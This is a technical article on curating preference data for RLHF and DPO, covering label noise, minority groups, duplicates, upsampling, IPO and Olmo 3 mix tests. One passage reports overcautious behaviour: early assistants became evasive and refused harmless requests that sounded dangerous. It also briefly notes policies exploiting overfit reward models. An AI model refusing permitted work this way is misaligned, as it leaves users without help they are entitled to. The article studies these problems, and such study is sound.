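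Relabelling is the most reliable remedy, but collecting extra labels for every pair is usually wasteful. If each label has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three labels is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. An error rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of pairs needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so 10,000 pairs with three labels each are worth about 6,300 clean pairs, while 30,000 pairs with one label each are worth about 10,800. Extra labels are more useful for pairs where reward models' predictions contradict the existing label, and for a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

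### Why the majority takes over

If the labels are honest and people disagree, there are no errors to correct. But if these pairs are left as they are, a dataset with 70 per cent of labels for one style and 30 per cent for another generally won't produce a model that uses the two styles in those proportions.

A 70/30 split has a best-fitting gap of 0.85. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, reaching that gap multiplies the odds of the majority style by $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. The table treats each style as a single response and assumes the reference model used both equally often.

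| Labels for the majority style | Best-fitting gap | Change in odds, β = 0.1 | Share of answers in that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | × 1.5 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | × 7.4 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | × 58 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | × 4,800 | 99.98% |

With $\beta$ at 1, the 70/30 split would produce 70 per cent of answers in the majority style. Real training stops before reaching these figures, and a model's style may also depend on cues in the prompt. But RLHF with the same $\beta$ has the same optimum, so switching to it doesn't remove the tendency towards the majority style.

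Labels also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income user and minus 1 point to every other user, who finds it annoying. If 20 per cent of users have low incomes, showing it gains an average of 1.2 points per user. Yet 80 per cent of the labels are against it, so the model learns a gap of 1.39 in favour of leaving it out.

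When every pair of responses is equally likely to appear, the fitted scores provably rank responses by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, and so can annotators. There is also a proof that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, so a developer who wants to give weight to strong preferences has to ask annotators how strong they are.

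Training a reward model on every individual label instead of the majority verdict does little to help it identify pairs that annotators disagree on. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods with Llama 3 8B. On new pairs, the reward models scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, and the gap between the scores detected disagreement slightly worse than chance. A reward model that gave each response a mean and a variance could pick the disputed pair out of one disputed and one agreed pair 58 to 62 per cent of the time, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. That is accurate enough for choosing pairs for human review but not for dropping pairs automatically, and training such a model requires several labels per pair.

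### Training for more than one group

If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, the simplest step is to include the group, or the preference itself, in the prompt. The model can then learn a different answer for each group, so the two sets of labels no longer conflict. This only helps if the deployed chatbot also receives that information. Otherwise, the developer has to choose how a single model should trade off the groups' preferences.

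*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly a majority's preferences outweigh a minority's. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on their combined labels.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
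| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 2:1, the minority's accuracy had already fallen by 22 points, and making the minority five times rarer lowered it by only another 7. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even for a group that supplies a third of the labels.

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, then repeatedly improves the chatbot for whichever group is currently worst off. If the groups are unknown, it starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their labels, retrains, and repeats. In the experiment, it sorted all the simulated annotators correctly after four rounds. On one pair of tastes, the trained model's win rate against the original was 57.5 per cent for the majority group and 60.0 for the minority. RLHF with a single reward model and a 10:1 ratio between the groups gave 55.1 and 45.1. These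 win rates come from only 50 prompts, so a difference of a few points means little, but the minority's gain of about 15 points is large.

MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models, a record of who labelled what, and enough labels from each group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the MaxMin-RLHF film-review experiment, in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its results approached the majority's. Below that share, the minority's reward model had too little data to learn from.

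Mukherjee and colleagues give the groups' reward models a shared layer, which learns from the whole dataset, and a small separate part for each group. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent over MaxMin-RLHF, with the clearest benefit for small minorities. The method requires the groups to be known and works only to the extent that the groups share preferences.

For DPO, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, change the weights during training instead of repeating a minority's pairs beforehand. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of that name.) The objective is to minimise the loss of the worst-off group:

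$$\min_\pi \max_g L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

where $D_g$ is the data from group $g$. Each time a pair from a group comes up, the algorithm raises that group's weight by an amount that depends on the pair's loss, adjusted for the group's size, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Groups that the model keeps getting wrong gradually gain influence.

The researchers tested a variant of this on Gemma 2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, naming the country in each prompt. It improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-off country compared with the same loss function without group weights. The algorithm gave the most weight to the second and fifth groups. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and because Japan had the most data, balancing the groups by size would not have given it extra weight.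 The method needs group labels, can lower average performance, and offers little benefit when groups are equally large and hard to learn. It also can't satisfy two groups that want opposite answers to the same prompt.

### Balancing helpfulness and safety

Anthropic's HH dataset shows how helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how annotators chose the more helpful response in one set of conversations and compared responses for harm in another. Early models trained on both sets became evasive, recommending professional help even when users showed only slight distress.

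Siththaranjan and colleagues later measured the effect of each half on a reward model. They recorded how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured its accuracy on ordinary pairs labelled for helpfulness.

| Training pairs from HH | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
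| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |

Adding the harmlessness pairs to the helpfulness pairs produced more than half of the possible reduction in harmful preferences and about a fifth of the possible loss in helpfulness accuracy. Removing the helpfulness pairs then made the reward model useless for judging helpfulness. The trade-off is not linear, so several ratios are worth testing, but three mixes are too few to find the best one. These figures describe how a reward model chooses between two given answers, and they may not predict how often a chatbot trained on its scores will refuse.

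The same researchers reduced the conflict without changing the ratio. They trained a reward model to output a distribution of scores and ranked each response by a score near the bottom of its distribution, which penalises answers that are good for one goal and terrible for the other. With the better of two versions, the share of harmful preferences fell from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, while helpfulness accuracy was 66.2 per cent, 2 points below that of the ordinary reward model trained on both sets.

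Setting the share of safety pairs is not enough, because a safety pair may favour either refusing or answering. Suppose 1,000 pairs have prompts that sound dangerous, and refusing is the chosen response in 900 of them. A model that recognises only the dangerous tone learns a gap of 2.20 in favour of refusing, and will also refuse to explain how to kill a Linux process. If refusing is chosen in only 500 of the pairs, tone alone doesn't predict the chosen response, and the model has to learn what makes a request harmful. Cohere followed this approach for Command A, balancing the data for refusing and the data for answering separately.

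The developer should also test the two behaviours separately, with one set of harmful requests and another of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A general chat benchmark is a poor substitute for these tests. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language-model judge pairs on which people disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the complying response won 68 per cent of the time and lost 18 per cent. A developer who used such a judge's win rate to choose the ratio would tend to include too few refusals.

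## Removing duplicates and upsampling rare pairs

A developer whose dataset has too few refusals, or too few pairs about Welsh inheritance law, can raise their share by repeating the existing ones. Accidental duplicates also raise the share of pairs that nobody meant to emphasise. In both cases, the model may start to memorise particular answers instead of learning what makes one answer better than another.

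### Copies, shared prompts and extra epochs

Exact repeats often come from merging datasets. TuluDPO includes much of UltraFeedback, for example, so combining the two repeats many pairs. Copies distort the balance of labels. Suppose ten pairs each compare a blunt answer with a warm one, and seven of the labels favour warmth. A model that detects only the tone learns a gap of 0.85 in favour of warm answers. If one of the three opposing pairs appears five times after the merge, there are seven labels on each side and the gap falls to zero.

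When five annotators independently judge the same comparison, they produce five pairs with identical text, but each label is new evidence. The developer should therefore delete copies of a single judgement and keep separate judgements. Telling them apart requires a record of who made each judgement. Without that record, it is safer to treat identical pairs from different source datasets as copies.

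Pairs that share a prompt but have different responses add information, though less than the same number of pairs with different prompts. An extra *epoch*, or pass over the whole dataset, repeats every pair equally, so each pair type's share of the training data stays the same. Training for one epoch with every pair duplicated is almost the same as training for two epochs on the original dataset, apart from the order of the pairs and the learning-rate schedule. Duplicates in only one part of a dataset therefore amount to extra epochs on that part alone.

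### Rankings and the InstructGPT reward model

The best-known case of pairs that share a prompt is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, with 33,000 prompts in the training data for the reward model. A ranking of $K$ responses gives

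$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. If every pair has the same weight, a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as a prompt with four.

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, six times as many as a ranking of four, but it contains only about four times as much information. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways and nine in 362,880, so identifying the order takes 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 bits for nine. The number of pairs grows faster than the information because some pairs follow from others. If $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, then $A$ beats $C$.

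Shuffling the pairs can also lead to overfitting. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, and shuffling scatters these across the training run. The model may then update on the same response eight separate times in a single epoch, which is close to training on it for eight epochs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2023), a blog post named after the paper, gives this as the reason that reward models overfit quickly on shuffled pairs.

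Ouyang and colleagues instead put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element and averaged their losses:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Each response now contributes to one update per epoch, and every prompt has the same total weight. The paper's main text justifies the method by the computation it saves. The network processes each of the nine responses once, instead of processing 72 responses in 36 separate pairs.

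Averaging arguably gives long rankings too little weight, since a ranking of nine responses then counts no more than a ranking of four. This is usually a smaller error than giving the longer ranking six times as much weight. In DPO, the developer can divide each pair's loss by the number of pairs with the same prompt. This corrects the weights, but the model will still train on the same response several times per epoch unless all of that response's pairs are in the same batch.

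### More pairs from the same prompts

UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and the version that most developers use for DPO has one pair per prompt. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) formed more pairs from the same responses, increasing the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000, which is nearly all six possible pairs for each prompt. The number of prompts stayed at 64,000.

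After DPO, the model trained on 383,000 pairs had about the same average score as the model trained on 64,000. Scores on AlpacaEval, GSM8K and DROP (a test of reasoning about short passages) fell slightly as the number of pairs grew. Several scores rose noticeably when the researchers instead added pairs with new prompts. They concluded that it is better to add new prompts than more pairs per prompt.

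The experiment changed the kinds of pairs as well as the number per prompt. A single pair can use the best of the four responses as the chosen one, but in three of the six possible pairs, the chosen response is only second or third best. Many of the added pairs must also have narrow quality gaps. Mediocre chosen responses and near-ties can both weaken DPO, so repeated prompts may not be the main reason the extra pairs failed to help. The practical advice is the same, because forming every possible pair causes all three problems.

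Prompts can also repeat between stages of training. Lambert and colleagues compared DPO on 100,000 prompts reused from SFT with DPO on new prompts from the same sources. The new prompts worked slightly better, but the best mix contained both kinds, so a preference dataset doesn't need to exclude every prompt used in SFT.

A much smaller experiment suggests the same conclusion. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. Shakespeare's continuation was always the chosen response, and the model's attempt was the rejected one. Feng and Yang scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the original, on a scale of 0 to 100.

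| Pairs | Prompts | Change in chrF from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 sonnets from the SFT data | +0.19 |
| 65 | 65 sonnets not used for SFT | +0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65, with five rejected responses each | 0 |

The last figure is zero because no checkpoint from that run beat the SFT model. Feng and Yang blame the narrow set of prompts, which the model saw repeatedly with slightly different rejected continuations. Each of Shakespeare's continuations was also the chosen response in five pairs. But the gains in the other two rows are no larger than the typical spread between random seeds (about 0.3), and the test set had only 12 sonnets. The study shows that the 260 extra pairs brought no benefit, but it is too small to measure how much harm they did.

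### Why a second epoch can hurt

Cohere says its Command A reward models collapsed in a second epoch of training, but gives no figures. Overfitting isn't always this harmful. InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit by validation loss after one epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 because human ratings kept improving. Overfitting is more harmful in a reward model because reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly.

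*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces the problem to comparisons that occur only a few times. Suppose three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times but the first with the third only once. The 1,000 labels give a good estimate of the gap between the first two responses, but the single label has a 27 per cent chance of favouring the third response over the first. Whichever response it favours, a reward model trained for long enough becomes certain of the result, because a wider score gap always fits a single label better. If the label favours the third response, that response ends up with the highest score, and reinforcement learning would then teach the language model to write it.

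Stopping early avoids this. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one gradient step changes each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. In the example, the first response wins about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons and loses 269, for a difference of +462. The second has −462 and the third has +1 or −1, depending on the single label, so the first response scores highest either way. With further training, the updates from the common comparison shrink towards zero as the gap between its two scores settles, while updates from the rare one keep moving the scores in the same direction.

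Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, replaces the labels between epochs. If $y$ is the current label, with 1 for a win, and $p$ is the probability that the model now gives to that win, the new label is

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,p$$

The experiments with language models used $\lambda = 0.7$. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.95 after the first epoch, the new label is 0.965 and the target gap is 3.3. If the model gives it only 0.55, the new label is 0.685 and the target gap is 0.8. Labels stay strong for comparisons that resemble many others and move towards a tie for isolated ones.

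To test this, the researchers relabelled HH with a six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters. With ordinary labels, all three began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with smoothing the test loss kept falling. When the researchers trained a small language model with the ordinary reward model, the true score of its answers began to fall after a few thousand steps. The score kept rising when they used the smoothed reward model.

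These results come from small models and simulated labels, and the method returned to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch. Smoothing also has to stop at some point, because the paper's analysis shows that every label would otherwise drift to 0.5. Smoothing protects the model from rare comparisons by preventing it from learning from them, so it can undo the effect of upsampling valuable rare pairs. Rare pairs with checked labels should keep their original labels.

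*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several models on separate parts of the dataset and combines them with a worst-case rule that favours responses on which they agree. A misleading comparison that occurs once can then affect only one of the models. The developer has to remove exact repeats first, because copies of a pair could end up in several parts of the dataset and create false agreement.

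Extra epochs may not always be harmful, but they are a poor substitute for new data. Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing, using ordinary labels instead of preference pairs. Two epochs over 283,000 examples gave an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, of 86.2 out of 100. Training for 20 epochs over 28,300 examples, which is the same total number of examples, gave about 82.9.

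### Bounding the gap with IPO

DPO's gap on a repeated pair keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Suppose an update at full weight would widen the gap by 1. The first update has weight 0.5, so the gap becomes 0.5. Later updates have less and less weight, and the gap reaches 2.3 after ten exposures, 3.0 after 20 and 4.6 after 100. Each tenfold increase in repetition adds about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 3.0 means that training has multiplied the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's by about ten trillion.

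Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this growth to the quantity that DPO maximises. DPO's underlying objective rewards the log-odds of winning, which rise as much when the win probability goes from 99 to 99.9 per cent as when it goes from 50 to 91. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), rewards the win probability itself. For a single pair, its loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\ln \rho_c - \ln \rho_r - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

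where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ are again the ratios of trained to reference probability. The loss is zero when the difference between the two logarithms equals $1/(2\beta)$, and it rises again beyond that point. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target is 5, so training stops when the chosen response has become 148 times more probable relative to the rejected one. Repeating the pair 20 times brings the model to the target sooner but doesn't push it any further.

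When labels for a pair conflict, the gap in implicit reward that best fits IPO's loss is $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ in favour of one response, where $p$ is the share of labels that prefer that response.

| Labels in favour of *A* | Best-fitting implicit gap, DPO | Best-fitting implicit gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

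In a toy test with three possible responses, the researchers compared each pair once, with labels that ranked the three consistently. DPO gave all the probability to the top response, however large $\beta$ was. IPO stayed close to the reference model when $\beta$ was large.

IPO applies the same target to every pair, so a near-tie with a single hard label gets the same target as a comparison between working and broken code. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens training on pairs whose true gap is small and weakens it on pairs whose true gap is large.

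*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the target may also be too small to correct the reference model. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a perfect fit to IPO's loss improves the ratio by a factor of 148, so the rejected response is still almost seven times as probable. This matters for rare pairs because a model is more likely to start out wrong on a subject it has seldom seen. A lower $\beta$ raises the target for every pair, including the common ones.

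Cohere tried IPO and DPO for Command A's instruction-following stage but chose a third method, SRPO, which did best across its evaluations. IPO is therefore worth testing when a developer can't remove the repetition from a dataset, but there is little reason to prefer it by default. IPO also doesn't correct the balance of labels when copies have distorted it. In the earlier example with seven labels on each side, IPO learns a gap of zero, as DPO does.

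### Repeating, weighting or collecting new pairs

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 1,000 rare ones, and the developer wants these to have about 20 times as much influence.

| Method | Pairs per epoch | Rare pairs' share | Distinct rare pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Repeat each rare pair 20 times | 119,000 | 16.8% | 1,000 |
| Multiply each rare pair's loss by 20 | 100,000 | 16.8% of the weight | 1,000 |
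| Collect 19,000 new rare pairs | 119,000 | 16.8% | 20,000 |
| Keep only 4,950 of the common pairs | 5,950 | 16.8% | 1,000 |

Repetition and loss weighting give the same gradient on average. If $w$ is the number of repeats or the weight, the sum over one epoch, with the model's parameters held fixed, is

$$\sum_{\text{common}} \nabla_\theta L_i + w \sum_{\text{rare}} \nabla_\theta L_i$$

In practice the parameters change after every batch, so repetition and weighting spread the influence of rare pairs differently. With batches of 128 pairs, repetition puts about 21 rare pairs in each batch. With weighting, the average batch contains 1.3 rare pairs, each with a weight of 20, and 28 per cent of batches contain none. Training then alternates between steps without rare pairs and steps that one or two of them dominate. Many training programs also limit the size of each update, which shrinks these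 large steps. Repetition is smoother but takes 19 per cent more computation per epoch.

Only new pairs add information. If the model sees the same 1,000 pairs 20 times each per epoch, it can lower the loss by memorising them. 20,000 distinct pairs are harder to memorise and cover more of the subject. The new pairs should use new prompts as far as possible, because Tulu 3 gained little from additional pairs on old prompts. A developer who can't collect 19,000 new pairs could collect 1,000 and repeat all 2,000 rare pairs ten times each. Rare pairs would then make up the same share of the dataset as if the original 1,000 were repeated 20 times, but twice as many of them would be distinct.

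Upsampling also repeats labelling errors. If 10 per cent of the 1,000 rare pairs are labelled wrongly and each pair appears 20 times per epoch, the model sees 2,000 wrong examples in each epoch. Checking all 1,000 pairs by hand before upsampling them is worth doing, and takes about 17 hours at a minute per pair.

The developer also has to decide whether to increase the total amount of training. Repeating rare pairs makes each epoch longer, while upsampling with the total fixed, as Olmo 3 does with whole subjects, leaves less room for other data.

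### When the extra weight fades

How much upsampling achieves depends on whether the rare pairs contradict the common ones. Suppose 99,000 common pairs favour long answers and 1,000 rare pairs favour short ones, perhaps because they come from users who want a quick fact. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt, it has to fit both with a single gap, and the best fit is 4.60 in favour of long answers. Repeating the rare pairs 20 times lowers the gap to 1.60, so the model still prefers long answers, but much less strongly.

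If the model can tell the prompts apart, it can fit both groups completely, and their relative weights matter less as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this with networks that classified images as cats or dogs. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, this strongly affected how many images the networks put in each class. After 1,000 epochs the effect had disappeared, and networks with different weights agreed about individual images at least as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point. This held even when they flipped 5 per cent of the labels, since the networks could memorise the flipped labels too.

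Upsampling rare pairs matters less as the reward gaps between chosen and rejected responses grow. Once a gap $m$ is large, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to it is roughly $e^{-m}$ in size. A pair with 20 times the weight therefore has the same gradient as an ordinary pair when its gap is larger by $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. This upsampling gives the rare pairs a lead of only about 3, which is substantial when the other gaps are around 2 but hardly matters when they have reached 30. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect.

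Preference training is usually too short for the effect of weights to vanish. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise paraphrases. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights the results took more than 100 epochs to settle. A DPO run of one to three epochs is much closer to the early stage, when weights matter. Weights can also make a difference on preference pairs, since group-robust DPO, which gives more weight to groups the model gets wrong, has improved results in survey data for the group it performs worst on.

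The weights' effect also depends on regularisation. In the image experiments, a penalty on large parameters, which keeps gaps from growing without limit, preserved some of the effect, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated setting. IPO's bounded target should work somewhat like the penalty, though Byrd and Lipton didn't test it.

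Unlike weighting, removing examples had a lasting effect. When the researchers removed many of the cat or dog images, the networks assigned more test images to the larger class, and giving the smaller class more weight did not restore the balance. They suggest removing examples from the larger class instead of weighting when the dataset is big enough. Matching the 1,000 rare pairs this way would mean discarding 95 per cent of the common ones, which is rarely sensible.

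All of Byrd and Lipton's evidence comes from classifiers, so it doesn't show how many times a developer can repeat a rare preference pair before the model stops benefiting, or whether repetition or weighting works better in DPO. The developer has to find the right factor by comparing runs, for example with the rare pairs repeated once, three times and ten times.

### How a few hundred pairs can bias a reward model

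A small group of pairs can have a large effect without upsampling. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed every pair containing the format they were studying, either bold type or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected one was the same response without it. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B Instruct on the mixture for one epoch.

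To measure the bias, they used another 200 pairs for each format, again with two responses that differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model would prefer the formatted version half the time.

| Share of added pairs | Prefers bold version | Prefers list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not given | 79.5% |

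A share of 0.14 per cent, or at most about 100 pairs, was enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 points. At 0.7 per cent, or about 500 pairs, the reward model chose the bold version 88 per cent of the time.

These pairs were unusually effective because their labels were consistent, the two responses in each pair differed only in format, and the rest of the dataset had no examples of the format to contradict them. In an ordinary dataset, 500 pairs that favour bold type would compete with thousands in which the bold response won or lost for other reasons. The experiment shows that a small share of the data doesn't guarantee a small effect when nothing else in the data bears on the same feature. It doesn't show that every group with a 0.7 per cent share will bias a model.

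A reward model can still prefer a format that has been removed from its training data. The model trained without any bold type preferred it 57.5 per cent of the time, perhaps because of what the base model had learned earlier. The researchers also used their reward models to label 59,000 sets of five responses for DPO. All the resulting language models used more bold type and lists than the original model, including the one trained on labels from the reward model with no added pairs.

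If a rare behaviour is defined by one recognisable feature, such as giving a price in the user's currency, a few hundred new pairs that differ only in that feature may teach it better than 20 copies of existing pairs. A rare subject such as Welsh inheritance law has no such feature, so it needs varied prompts and correct answers.

### Warning signs

The most useful check is accuracy on two groups of held-out pairs, one with prompts that also occur in training and one with new prompts. If accuracy keeps rising on the familiar prompts but stalls or falls on the new ones, the model is memorising. Rare pairs need separate measurement, because 1,000 pairs out of 100,000 barely affect the overall figure. With 200 held-out rare pairs and an accuracy of about 70 per cent, the sampling error is roughly 3 points, so smaller differences between upsampling factors could easily be due to chance.

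Reward gaps can reveal overfitting to repeated pairs earlier than accuracy can. Suppose that after one epoch the average gap is 4.0 on the repeated rare pairs and 0.3 on held-out pairs about the same subject. The model has become almost certain about the pairs it has seen but has learned very little that applies to others. If the two gaps grow together, repetition is helping the model learn something that applies to unseen pairs. In DPO, dividing the implicit reward gap by $\beta$ shows how far the probabilities have moved from those of the reference model.

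Stock phrases are a third sign, and can appear even when the accuracy figures look good. If many of the repeated chosen responses open with "Under Welsh law, it depends on", the model may start to open answers about French law the same way. The developer can list word sequences common in the repeated responses and count how often they occur in the model's answers to unrelated prompts before and after training.

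Zhang and colleagues' test for formatting preferences works with any reward model. The developer takes a few hundred responses that use a format, such as bold text, removes the formatting, and counts how often the reward model scores the original higher. FsfairX, which scored the responses in the audit of five open datasets, scored the bold version higher 95.5 per cent of the time. If the rate is far from 50 per cent before upsampling, the developer has reason to check the repeated pairs for the same format.

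### How shared prompts leak into the test data

All of these checks fail if the held-out pairs are not new. Suppose every prompt has four ranked responses, which give six pairs, and the developer picks 10 per cent of all pairs at random as a test set. Nearly every test pair's prompt will also appear in the training data, and for 98 per cent of test pairs, both responses will too. If the training data contains $A$ over $C$ and $C$ over $B$, the model can predict $A$ over $B$ just from the scores it memorised for those responses.

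Upsampling before the split is even worse. With 20 copies of each rare pair and a random 10 per cent test set, almost every rare pair in the test set also appears in the training set, so accuracy on rare pairs will look excellent even if the model has learned little. The developer should remove duplicates, then split the data by prompt, and only then upsample rare pairs in the training set.

Splitting by prompt may not be enough if one person wrote many similar prompts. Ouyang and colleagues removed duplicate prompts and split the data by user, so that no user in the training set also appeared in the validation or test sets. If user records are missing, the developer can group prompts that share long word sequences and put each group entirely in one set.

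Prompts from public benchmarks can leak into the training data in the same way. UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Tulu 3 used a version of the dataset without those prompts, because a model trained on them could score well on TruthfulQA by memorizing the answers.

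## Testing the mix of subjects and sources

A dataset with no duplicates or wrong labels can still have too much code or too little chat. No formula gives the right share for each subject, because pairs about one subject also change a model's answers about others. Developers therefore train on several candidate mixes and compare the results. The most detailed public example for preference data is Olmo 3, and some of its results are easy to misread.

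### The procedure and its cost

The developer first fixes a budget, such as 100,000 pairs, so that each run gets the same amount of training and only the mix varies. The first run uses a near-uniform base mix. "Uniform" means that every prompt in the pool has the same chance of selection, so a subject with many prompts still gets a large share. Ettinger and colleagues made one exception and limited WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to 35 per cent of the mix.

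The developer then removes one subject at a time and trains a new model without it. Extra pairs from the remaining subjects should replace the removed ones, since otherwise the run also tests the effect of a smaller dataset. Ettinger and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

One test of a larger share of a subject combined 50,000 pairs from the base mix with 50,000 from that subject. This upsampling draws more examples instead of repeating old ones, but it halves the number of base pairs. A bad result may therefore come from removing base pairs rather than from adding pairs on the subject.

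The developer uses these results to compose a few mixes by judgement and compares them with the base mix. The developer then tests the best mix with a range of dataset sizes and learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters).

| Step | Training runs | Pairs processed |
|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 1 | 100,000 |
| Remove each of seven subjects | 7 | 700,000 |
| Raise each of three subjects | 3 | 300,000 |
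| Compare nine hand-made mixes | 9 | 900,000 |
| Sweep four sizes at three learning rates | 12 | 1,650,000 |
| Total | 32 | 3,650,000 |

The first four steps follow Olmo 3, with an assumed 100,000 pairs per run. The sweep is an invented example with runs of 50,000, 100,000, 150,000 and 250,000 pairs. Together, all the runs use about 14 times the 260,000 pairs that trained the final seven-billion-parameter model.

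Searching for the best mix takes more compute when the answers are long. So for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the team tested only the three best prompt mixes from the ordinary version instead of repeating the whole search. They generated new reasoning responses for each mix and kept the mix that worked best.

### What Olmo 3's subject tests found

The next table gives the average score on nine benchmarks, followed by the scores on the two that changed most. The last column is the average of the other seven: MMLU, BigBench-Hard, GPQA (difficult science questions), AGIEval (exam questions), MATH, LiveCodeBench and IFEval.

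| Training data | Average of nine | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 70.0 | 29.8 | 50.2 |
| Base mix | 54.3 | 68.5 | 45.4 | 53.5 |
| Without code | 53.6 | 65.9 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| Without maths | 54.4 | 67.0 | 42.9 | 54.2 |
| Without science | 52.8 | 60.0 | 39.6 | 53.6 |
| Without chat | 53.1 | 59.3 | 39.3 | 54.1 |
| Without instruction following | 50.3 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 52.8 |
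| Without safety | 51.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Without miscellaneous prompts | 48.3 | 38.6 | 31.2 | 52.1 |
| Extra code | 51.1 | 51.7 | 36.3 | 53.1 |
| Extra maths | 53.3 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 52.9 |
| Extra chat | 53.0 | 68.3 | 44.7 | 52.0 |

A developer looking only at the first column would keep the miscellaneous, instruction-following and safety prompts, and would not worry about maths. The miscellaneous group includes prompts that the SFT stage had not used. All three attempts to raise one subject lowered the average.

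The strangest result is that extra code made the model worse at code. Its HumanEval+ score fell from 68.5 to 51.7, which accounts for 1.9 of the 3.2 points lost from the nine-benchmark average. HumanEval+ also accounts for 55 to 60 per cent of the drop in the average in the three runs that each left out instruction-following, safety or miscellaneous prompts. Together, HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval 2 account for 82 to 94 per cent of the drop in all four runs.

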